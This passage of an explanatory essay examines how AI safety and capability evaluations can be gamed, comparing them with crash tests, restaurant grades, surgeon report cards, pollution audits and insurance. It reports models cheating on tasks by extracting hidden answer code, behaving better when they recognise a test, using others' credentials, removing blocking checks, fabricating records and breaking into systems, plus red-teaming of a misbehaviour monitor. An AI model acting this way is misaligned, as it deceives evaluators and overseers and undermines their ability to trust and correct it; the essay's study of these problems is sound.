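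METR ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates of Sol's time horizon.

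| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual scoring rule, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6 if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

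Time horizon measures capability, but the same lesson applies to safety scores. Counting cheating as failure seems right for customers, who get no working software from a model that copies the answer key. They would learn more from a separate cheating rate, because a model that cheats on 30% of tasks needs closer supervision than one that fails 30% without cheating.

Some tests are themselves faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted coding test. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the expected answer can pass a check that wrongly rejects other correct solutions, so a higher score may reflect memory rather than skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no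 longer a useful measure of coding ability.

Developers can also gain an advantage by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. The same practice would make the 3,000-task test unreliable. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing, but a developer that tested 27 equally good versions would have a 75% chance of getting at least one pass.

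Access to test data also affects scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2% of all Chatbot Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. In its experiments, training on even a limited amount of this data improved results by up to 112% on another test drawn from the same kind of requests. A developer with the data can fit its model to the voters' habits without making it better at anything else.

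### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety score can also rise because models are getting more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of chat models' results on common safety tests with their general capability and the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores were highly correlated with both. A developer could therefore train the bigger model it had already planned and advertise the higher score as progress on safety. This is one form of safetywashing, a term that also covers presenting publicity as progress on safety.

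Suppose that among existing models, one with 10 more points of capability typically scores 10 points higher on a safety test, and a model with a capability of 70 typically scores 75 for safety. If a developer raises its model's capability from 70 to 80 and its safety score rises from 75 to 85, that is the increase we would expect from the capability gain alone. If the developer keeps capability at 70 and the safety score still reaches 85, the extra 10 points probably come from safety work.

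A customer who wants fewer errors may not care whether a model makes fewer because it is more capable. But the reason matters for risks that grow with capability, because a more capable model may be better at identifying why a request is dangerous and also more useful to someone who gets past its safeguards. A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety test is good, since scores assigned by coin toss would be uncorrelated with it too.

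Ren and colleagues' result dates from 2024, and some newer measures seem to follow capability less closely. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, reliability barely changed as accuracy improved. On AILuminate, Google's small Gemma 2 got a higher grade than GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 3.1 got the same grade at 8 billion parameters as at 405 billion. Neither comparison repeats Ren and colleagues' test on current models, and AILuminate's grades are broad enough to hide a trend. Still, the two comparisons suggest that testers can find aspects of safety that developers won't improve just by building larger models.

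### Models that recognise a test

All these numbers are reliable only if models behave the same way in tests as they do in real use, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never detecting tests to detecting them nearly as often as American models. The Chinese models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

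If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. Suppose it fails 1% of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but only 0.05% of the time in tests it does. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the tester will measure a failure rate of about 0.15%, a seventh of the true rate. Running more tests will only make the tester more certain of the wrong number.

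*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a large effect of this kind from an informal experiment in November 2026. The experiment put two Claude models in a situation that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate at which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The line therefore doubled Fable 5.2's apparent advantage over Fable 5.1, from 23 percentage points to 46. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is a reason to be cautious about the very low cheating rates of the newest models in public tests.

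Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in similar real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

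The models often misjudged what the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it measured whether they respected warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it measured whether they could resist malicious instructions, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the genuine warning for a trick. In another experiment, telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved its score sharply up or down.

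Hsu and Arnesen work for OpenAI, which benefits from a finding that its coding tool behaves better with customers than in tests, and outsiders can't check the Codex records. They also acknowledge that they matched the tests to real cases only roughly. Still, their study and the Fable result together mean that a buyer can't correct a published failure rate by assuming it is too low, because the error can go either way and may differ between the models she is comparing.

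Good test results can be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR says it might worry more if future models misbehave much less in tests, since those models may have learned to avoid detection.

### What makes a measure harder to game

The simplest protection is for the tester to keep the official tasks private and replace them regularly, because a developer can't train its model on tasks it has never seen. But outsiders then can't repeat the test. AILuminate's use of both public and private prompts is a reasonable compromise. Anyone can run the public set, and a large gap between a system's public and private results would suggest that its developer had trained for the test. A second laboratory could rerun the private set under a confidentiality agreement.

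The tester should also set the rules before seeing any results, including how to count cheating and how many times a developer may enter. It should publish every official attempt. Both steps take little effort and would have prevented most of the trouble with private testing on Chatbot Arena. Gordienko and colleagues found that ranking by mean win rate instead of average score also makes rigging harder.

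Testers should report failure rates with margins of error, for a named version and its settings, so that developers get some credit for each reduction in failures. Grades are easier to read, and a label could show both. MLCommons is contributing to an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on how to build a useful benchmark. The standard might make results from different testers easier to compare.

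Test recognition is harder to deal with. Testers can copy real work more closely, but OpenAI has found that models can recognise even simulations based on real conversations if a simulated tool returns inconsistent answers. Newer models may also recognise tests that seemed realistic to earlier ones. OpenAI therefore also monitors models in actual use and has other AI agents search for misbehaviour. These automated auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Their findings depend on how much access and computing power they get, and don't show how often such behaviour occurs in practice, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. Buyers can't easily use these findings to compare developers, since a developer that searches harder will find more misbehaviour.

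Records of real use also have the advantage of size. No laboratory can run the 3 billion tasks needed to support a claim of one failure in a billion, but if 500 million people each give a chatbot one task a week, it completes that many in six weeks. Records of a catastrophe come too late, but records of near misses and smaller accidents could give buyers much better figures than any benchmark. Developers currently hold these records, and a developer whose record is worse than its rivals' has a strong reason to keep it private.

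## What safety ratings and audits did in other industries

Carmakers, restaurants, surgeons and factories also had reasons to keep poor safety records private. In each industry, someone eventually published ratings or changed the rules for auditors. Some became safer as a result, and some found easier ways to improve their scores.

### Crash tests

In 1997 Euro NCAP, a testing programme backed by European governments, motoring groups and consumer groups, began crash-testing popular cars and publishing the results as star ratings. Until then, buyers knew little about a car's safety except that it met the legal minimum. Carmakers objected that the tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but Volvo's S40 did so within months, and in 2001 Renault's Laguna became the first car to earn five.

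The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, runs its own crash tests and has compared its ratings with real accidents. It found that drivers of cars it rated good for frontal protection were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars it rated poor, so the ratings reflect real differences in safety. It is harder to tell how much the published ratings made cars safer, since laws and technology were changing too.

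Some carmakers designed their cars for the exact test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety added a crash in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and carmakers strengthened their cars to pass it. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn that rating on the passenger's side. The institute then began rating the passenger's side as well, and carmakers improved that side too.

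Pedestrian protection improved more slowly. Euro NCAP scored it separately from the start, but car buyers showed little interest in that score, and for years most cars protected their occupants much better than the people they hit. In 2009 Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection part of the overall star rating, which buyers did care about, so a maker that wanted five stars could no longer neglect pedestrians.

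### Restaurant grades and a disputed result

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without showing customers the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and two months later the county began issuing grade cards for restaurant windows, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that customers responded to restaurants' hygiene grade cards. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its hygiene score did. Where display was compulsory, the cards raised revenue by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and about 0.7% at B-grade restaurants, and lowered it by about 1% at C-grade restaurants.

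Average restaurant scores rose from about 75 to 90, but Jin and Leslie attribute only 4.4 points of the increase to compulsory display of score cards. Most of the rest came from changes in how inspectors marked. Where restaurants could choose whether to display their cards, scores rose by 3.25 points, though those restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory.

The most influential finding was that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading, and officials often cited this figure. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) argues that the grades did not cause the fall. A large salmonella outbreak from contaminated eggs had peaked across Southern California in the mid-1990s and was fading when the grade cards were introduced.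 In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, they found a similar "effect" of grading there, although none of those counties had changed its policy.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by a decline relative to central and northern California but accept that it is insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation, particularly since salmonella was already falling before 1998. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand. It is still unknown whether the grades made anyone healthier, and according to an earlier version of the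 reanalysis, better-designed studies lack the data to detect even a substantial effect.

*Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found other problems with the grades, including inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. But presentation can make a score more effective. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. A pop-up warning for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get another.

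### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that taking hard cases would not make a surgeon look worse. But surgeons know things about their patients that aren't in the data, and they can turn down someone who looks riskier than the adjustment assumes.

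Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 very sick ones, of whom 10% die. On average, 2.8 of the 100 patients die. If the surgeon turns away ten of the sick patients, the published death rate falls from 2.8% to 2%. But if 20% of those ten die without surgery, average deaths among the original 100 rise to 3.8. Adjusting the death rate for how sick patients were removes the advantage of turning them away only to the extent that the database records the signs of illness the surgeon saw.

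In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this behaviour in national records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. They followed patients who had surgery and everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, because surgeons can select the first group but not the second. Compared with other states, surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania performed more bypasses after the report cards and shifted them towards healthier patients. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest. In a survey the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

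The report cards did some good. According to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, a larger share of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for them. Other researchers found dramatic improvements in New York's surgical results, but they studied only patients who had surgery, so they could not count harm to those whom surgeons refused. Dranove and colleagues measured only short-run effects, and hospitals may have improved later.

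An AI developer could raise its score in a similar way by training a chatbot to refuse difficult medical questions. Testers can easily spot this if they use a fixed list of questions and report refusals separately. Scores based on records of real use are easier to inflate, because a developer can also turn away risky customers, who may then go to a less careful rival.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

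A dirty kitchen or a poor surgeon mostly harms diners or patients, but a factory's pollution mostly harms people who buy nothing from it. Some of the worst AI failures would also mostly harm people who aren't customers. The best evidence on how to audit this kind of harm comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit yearly reports from outside auditors, who visit three times a year to measure pollution. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit cost about $480 on average, while taking and analysing the required samples would have cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors evidently weren't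 taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly picked about half of 473 plants and worked with the state regulator to change the rules for them.

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to do the work properly.
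3. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also rechecked plants still audited under the old rules. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. The new rules cut such false readings by about 80%.

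Auditors cheated on the readings for soot and dust from boilers. Under the old rules, they reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but rechecks found that 59% did. The auditors favoured numbers slightly below the limit, which made a plant appear compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

| Soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
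| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecks | 19% | 14% |

As the table shows, the reform didn't end false reporting in Gujarat, but it did get more honest reports from the same auditors. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants under the new rules.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction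 shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts in pollution. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties, which gave plants slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest report. When its own inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

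The trial tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The changes probably depend on one another. For example, if plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor gains from being known as lenient, even if the fee covers the work. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonuses began, which is some separate evidence for the bonuses. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

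Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results could weaken if the people doing the rechecks began colluding with auditors.

### Raters paid by the firms they rate

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually chooses and pays the agency. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

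Griffin and Tang studied ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold to investors. They found that at one credit rating agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings judged these products more accurately than the staff who issued the ratings and dealt more closely with clients. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Investors saw the issuing team's rating, even though the agency had better information internally.

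A few large agencies dominate the credit rating market, which might give them reason to protect their reputations. Duflo and colleagues think that concentration can improve incentives, but that recent American history shows it isn't enough without oversight. After the financial crisis, reforms mostly left borrowers choosing and paying the agencies that rate them. New York's attorney general, for instance, got agencies to require payment upfront, which made it harder for a borrower to withhold the fee over a bad rating but still let it choose the agency. An AI developer that picks its own evaluator creates the same conflict of interest, even if the evaluator is competent and means well.

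### Volkswagen's test detector

Independent testing doesn't help much if the product behaves differently during the test. In September 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of using software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. About 11 million diesel cars worldwide had the software. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

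Volkswagen owners had little chance of noticing the problem because it mostly harmed other people. University researchers exposed it by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The closest equivalent for AI is to monitor models in real use, as OpenAI does. Unlike Volkswagen's test detector, which engineers wrote on purpose, an AI model's ability to recognise tests can develop without anyone intending it, so punishing dishonest developers would not remove the whole problem.

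### How far the conditions hold for AI

Crash ratings have the strongest record partly because cars crash often enough for researchers to check the ratings against deaths. Restaurant grades are much harder to check. Los Angeles averaged only 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in the late 1990s, so a 20% fall would mean about 43 fewer admissions. An outbreak linked to one chicken producer later put about 186 Californians in hospital.

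Everyday AI errors are frequent enough for researchers to check whether a rating reduces them, if developers share their records, but disasters are too rare. Suppose the AI industry had four serious accidents a year and a new rating cut that to three. Researchers would need about 55 years of records from before the rating and another 55 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, so nobody could confirm in time that a rating for catastrophic risk worked.

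A crash rating also stays useful because a car model changes little for several years. AI products change much faster. Fable 5 had two successors within about five months, and those two behaved so differently in the forbidden-shortcut experiment that a rating of one would be a poor guide to the other. Regular audits with random rechecks suit such a product better than a single certificate, but they cost more. Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms to share the work, while few organisations can test a frontier model.

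A visible, credible score can change what buyers choose when the harm falls on them, as restaurant grades did for diners in Los Angeles. Scores should also work for AI failures that hurt the buyer, such as deleting files or inventing figures. However, Leslie cautioned that one standard grade suits restaurants better than products whose buyers want different things (Stanford GSB, 2005), as AI customers do.

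When harm falls on outsiders, someone other than the customer has to act on the score. In Gujarat, the regulator did. It was willing to disconnect a plant's electricity, and about one plant in ten had lost its utilities at least once in the year before the trial. Neighbouring Maharashtra publishes star ratings for factory emissions, and J-PAL reports that in a pilot, rated plants were more likely to receive a legally enforceable notice from the regulator. So even a public rating may work largely through officials.

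Gujarat's results are encouraging for dealing with a lone developer that doesn't follow its rivals on safety. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report, cut their pollution the most. An AI regulator that penalised only the worst safety records could have a similar effect, provided that developers couldn't choose their auditors and the penalty cost more than the improvement.

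## Independent audits, certification and insurance for AI

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require audits of AI developers. Its law lets each developer hire its own auditor and sets fines too small to matter much to a frontier developer, so it lacks much of what made Gujarat's reformed audits work. Other schemes reward developers for safety, such as with cheaper insurance or a certificate that customers trust.

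| Scheme | Who checks | Who pays the checker | What gets checked | What the developer can gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | The developer | Whether it follows its own safety framework | Fines of up to $3 million |
| California SB 813 (voluntary) | A state-approved auditor | Usually the developer | Risks and internal controls | Evidence to use in court |
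| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The public | Legal compliance and the model itself | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, or loss of the European market |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | An outside auditor | Presumably the company | Internal controls | Reputation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | The company | Management procedures | A certificate to show customers |
| AIUC-1 | An approved auditor | The company | An AI agent's behaviour and the controls around it | A certificate and easier access to insurance |
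| Liability insurance | The insurer | The company, through its premium | The likely cost of claims | A lower premium, or no cover |
| Evaluators inside the company | A nonprofit such as METR | Donors | Internal data and safety practices | Reputation |

### Audits against a developer's own promises

Illinois's SB 315 resembles earlier laws in California and New York, which require large developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) identifies the yearly independent audit as the significant addition. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

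Audits under the act begin on January 1, 2028, and examine whether a developer complies with its own safety framework, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work. But the audit will be easier to pass for a developer whose framework promises less. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, it removed a commitment that a future auditor could have checked.

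The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, which presumably rules out owning its shares. But an auditor may still hope to be hired again next year, which gives it a reason to please the developer. Gujarat's auditors had the same reason to please the plants they inspected.

A first violation can cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion between July and September 2026, or about $3 million every 24 minutes. Publicity may matter more than the fines, because the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit within 30 days. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the results. The act gives victims no new right to sue, but lawyers in an ordinary negligence case could quote a published finding that the developer had ignored its own rules.

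### What California's law is worth in court

SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, gives developers almost no legal benefit, but an early version offered much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that that version would have let approved private organisations certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

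Suppose a developer expects victims to sue for $100 million and win 40% of it. If a certificate cut that share to 25%, the developer would save $15 million. Many developers would pay for a demanding inspection to save that much, but they would prefer the least demanding inspector whose certificate a court would accept.

Legislators removed the presumption. Under the signed text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A court might well have considered such an audit without this law, and an audit that found faults could help the victim. Failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

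By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for recognising competent auditors, which the law calls independent verification organisations. The law doesn't certify developers, and no developer has to hire an auditor. An auditor may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. By the same date, the agency must also set up procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's recognition that cover conflicts of interest and misleading audit reports.

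A companion law regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry that the agency must open by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of whether AI systems comply with California law. Anyone can report misconduct, and auditors who commit violations can be removed from the registry and referred to the attorney general.

The legislature also weakened AB 1405 before passing it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The signed version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a developer afterward therefore still has a reason to be lenient, although a general ban on relationships that would impair independence might cover the clearest cases.

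California could restore the legal presumption, but only for developers whose auditor the state picked at random. Passing the audit would then be worth a lot of money, and developers couldn't choose a lenient auditor.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine developers that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company earning revenue at Anthropic's rate, 3% would be about $2 billion.

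The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market, which is the clearest way to make safety a condition of doing business. Losing a tenth of its sales for a month would cost Anthropic about $560 million. The threat protects people who aren't customers as well as those who are, because the Commission can act even if every buyer is happy with the model.

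Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. The code calls for outside evaluations of the most powerful models, with some exceptions. Signing it makes compliance simpler to prove, and a developer that refuses, as Meta did, has to prove compliance another way. The incentive to comply depends on how strongly developers believe that the Commission will use its powers, and a regulator may hesitate to withdraw a product that millions of people rely on.

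The US federal government has preferred voluntary commitments to binding rules. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

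The accord might still do some good. A chief executive who had signed it publicly would be embarrassed to dismiss the auditor, and the six companies include most of the leading American developers. But a developer that decided safety was too expensive could leave without a financial penalty. The accord is also unlikely to excuse developers from the Illinois law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that federal rules can replace the state's requirements only if officials find them substantially equivalent or stricter.

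### Certifying procedures or testing behaviour

Companies can already buy certification from private organisations without waiting for governments. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certifier checks whether the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks, kept records and corrected problems. The certifier returns for regular checks, but it doesn't normally test the company's models by attacking them or counting their errors.

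A company could therefore have an excellent procedure for recording failures and a model that fails often, so a buyer can't use the certificate to tell which of two models is less likely to delete her files. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, about 18 months before it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The certificate still has some value, because good procedures may have helped Anthropic find the break-ins, and a company without any would be worse.

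AIUC-1 comes closer to answering that question. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance, introduced it in 2025 for AI agents. Auditors review a company's policies and controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent answers or misuse its tools. The company must repeat the technical tests at least every three months, which suits products that change quickly.

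| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | An organisation | A particular AI agent |
| Main evidence | Documents, records and interviews | Documents and tests of behaviour |
| A typical question | Does the company have a way to find and fix errors? | Does the agent invent answers under pressure? |
| What a pass leaves unknown | How often the product fails | How it behaves in situations nobody tested |

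Testing behaviour doesn't remove the other weaknesses. The company being certified pays for the certification, and the startup behind AIUC-1 earns more if more companies want its certificate. Companies also either pass or fail, so a developer that has met the standard gains nothing from doing better unless customers or insurers see the detailed results. And AIUC-1 mostly deals with failures in business software. A bank would learn more from the certificate about its customer-service agent than about the chance that the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

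### How liability reaches the price of insurance

Insurance can turn harm to outsiders into a cost for the developer, but only if the law makes the developer liable for that harm. In the earlier example, a safer model prevented 50 failures, each costing outsiders $300. The improvement cost $18,000 and the buyer would pay only $10,000 for it, so the sale failed. If the developer were liable for 60% of outsiders' losses and insured against this liability, an insurer that charged exactly what it expected to pay out would lower the premium by $9,000 (50 × $300 × 0.6). The improvement would then be worth $19,000 to the developer and the buyer together, and the sale would go ahead.

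Insurers can offer a discount for safer models only if they can tell which models are safer, so they have a reason to pay for good tests. Unlike an auditor hired by the developer, an insurer that is too lenient loses its own money, though it may still set prices too low to win customers.

Premiums give developers less incentive to prevent disasters than to prevent smaller accidents. Suppose an accident would cause $5 billion of harm and the developer's policy pays at most $500 million. The premium will reflect only the first tenth of the loss. The developer would owe the rest, but if it went bankrupt, the victims would bear whatever it couldn't pay.

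Insurers also worry about many customers making claims at once. An insurer might cover 10,000 businesses that each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If their accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will rarely see more than 130. If they all use the same model and one fault affects them all, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of a $10 billion bill. The average is $100 million in both cases, but the $10 billion bill could ruin the insurer.

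That helps explain why some insurers have moved to limit their coverage of AI. In late 2025 the American insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for claims arising from generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content).

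An exclusion doesn't reward a careful developer, because the insurer refuses the risk instead of pricing it. It may still have some effect on safety. A business whose policy no longer covers AI mistakes has to bear the losses itself or ask its supplier to, which gives one of them a new reason to care how often the mistakes happen.

Specialists have begun selling the missing cover. Munich Re has offered policies on the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a startup working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that can pay out when a model performs much worse than in its initial assessment. In early 2026 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs obtained insurance for its agents after certification under AIUC-1. These policies tie price to measured behaviour much more directly than general business policies do. They are most useful for ordinary errors that happen often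 enough to measure, and customers already had some reason to pay developers to prevent those errors.

### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who sees only what a developer chooses to send can miss a great deal. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By mid-October, Anthropic had given METR such access.

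Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from the security industry. John Strand, who owns the testing firm Black Hills Information Security, hoped every frontier developer would grant similar access. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs was more doubtful. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, noting that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Employee-level access also gives six people a large volume of documents to review, and they may never get to the important ones.

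But even a small team can find things that outside tests would miss. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March, with a similar result.

METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for risk assessments, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to models and free use of them. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in six months of 2026. But METR needs the developers' permission to do this work, and a company that disliked its conclusions could decline to invite it back. That risk might tempt an evaluator to soften its findings.

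METR's record with Anthropic suggests that it hasn't softened its reviews much. In May, METR (2026) assessed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI doing AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's most detailed review began before the new arrangement and was separate from it. From August 12 to October 29, its researchers studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's list of its sources, which included test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

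The report came out on November 5. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considered that number very uncertain.

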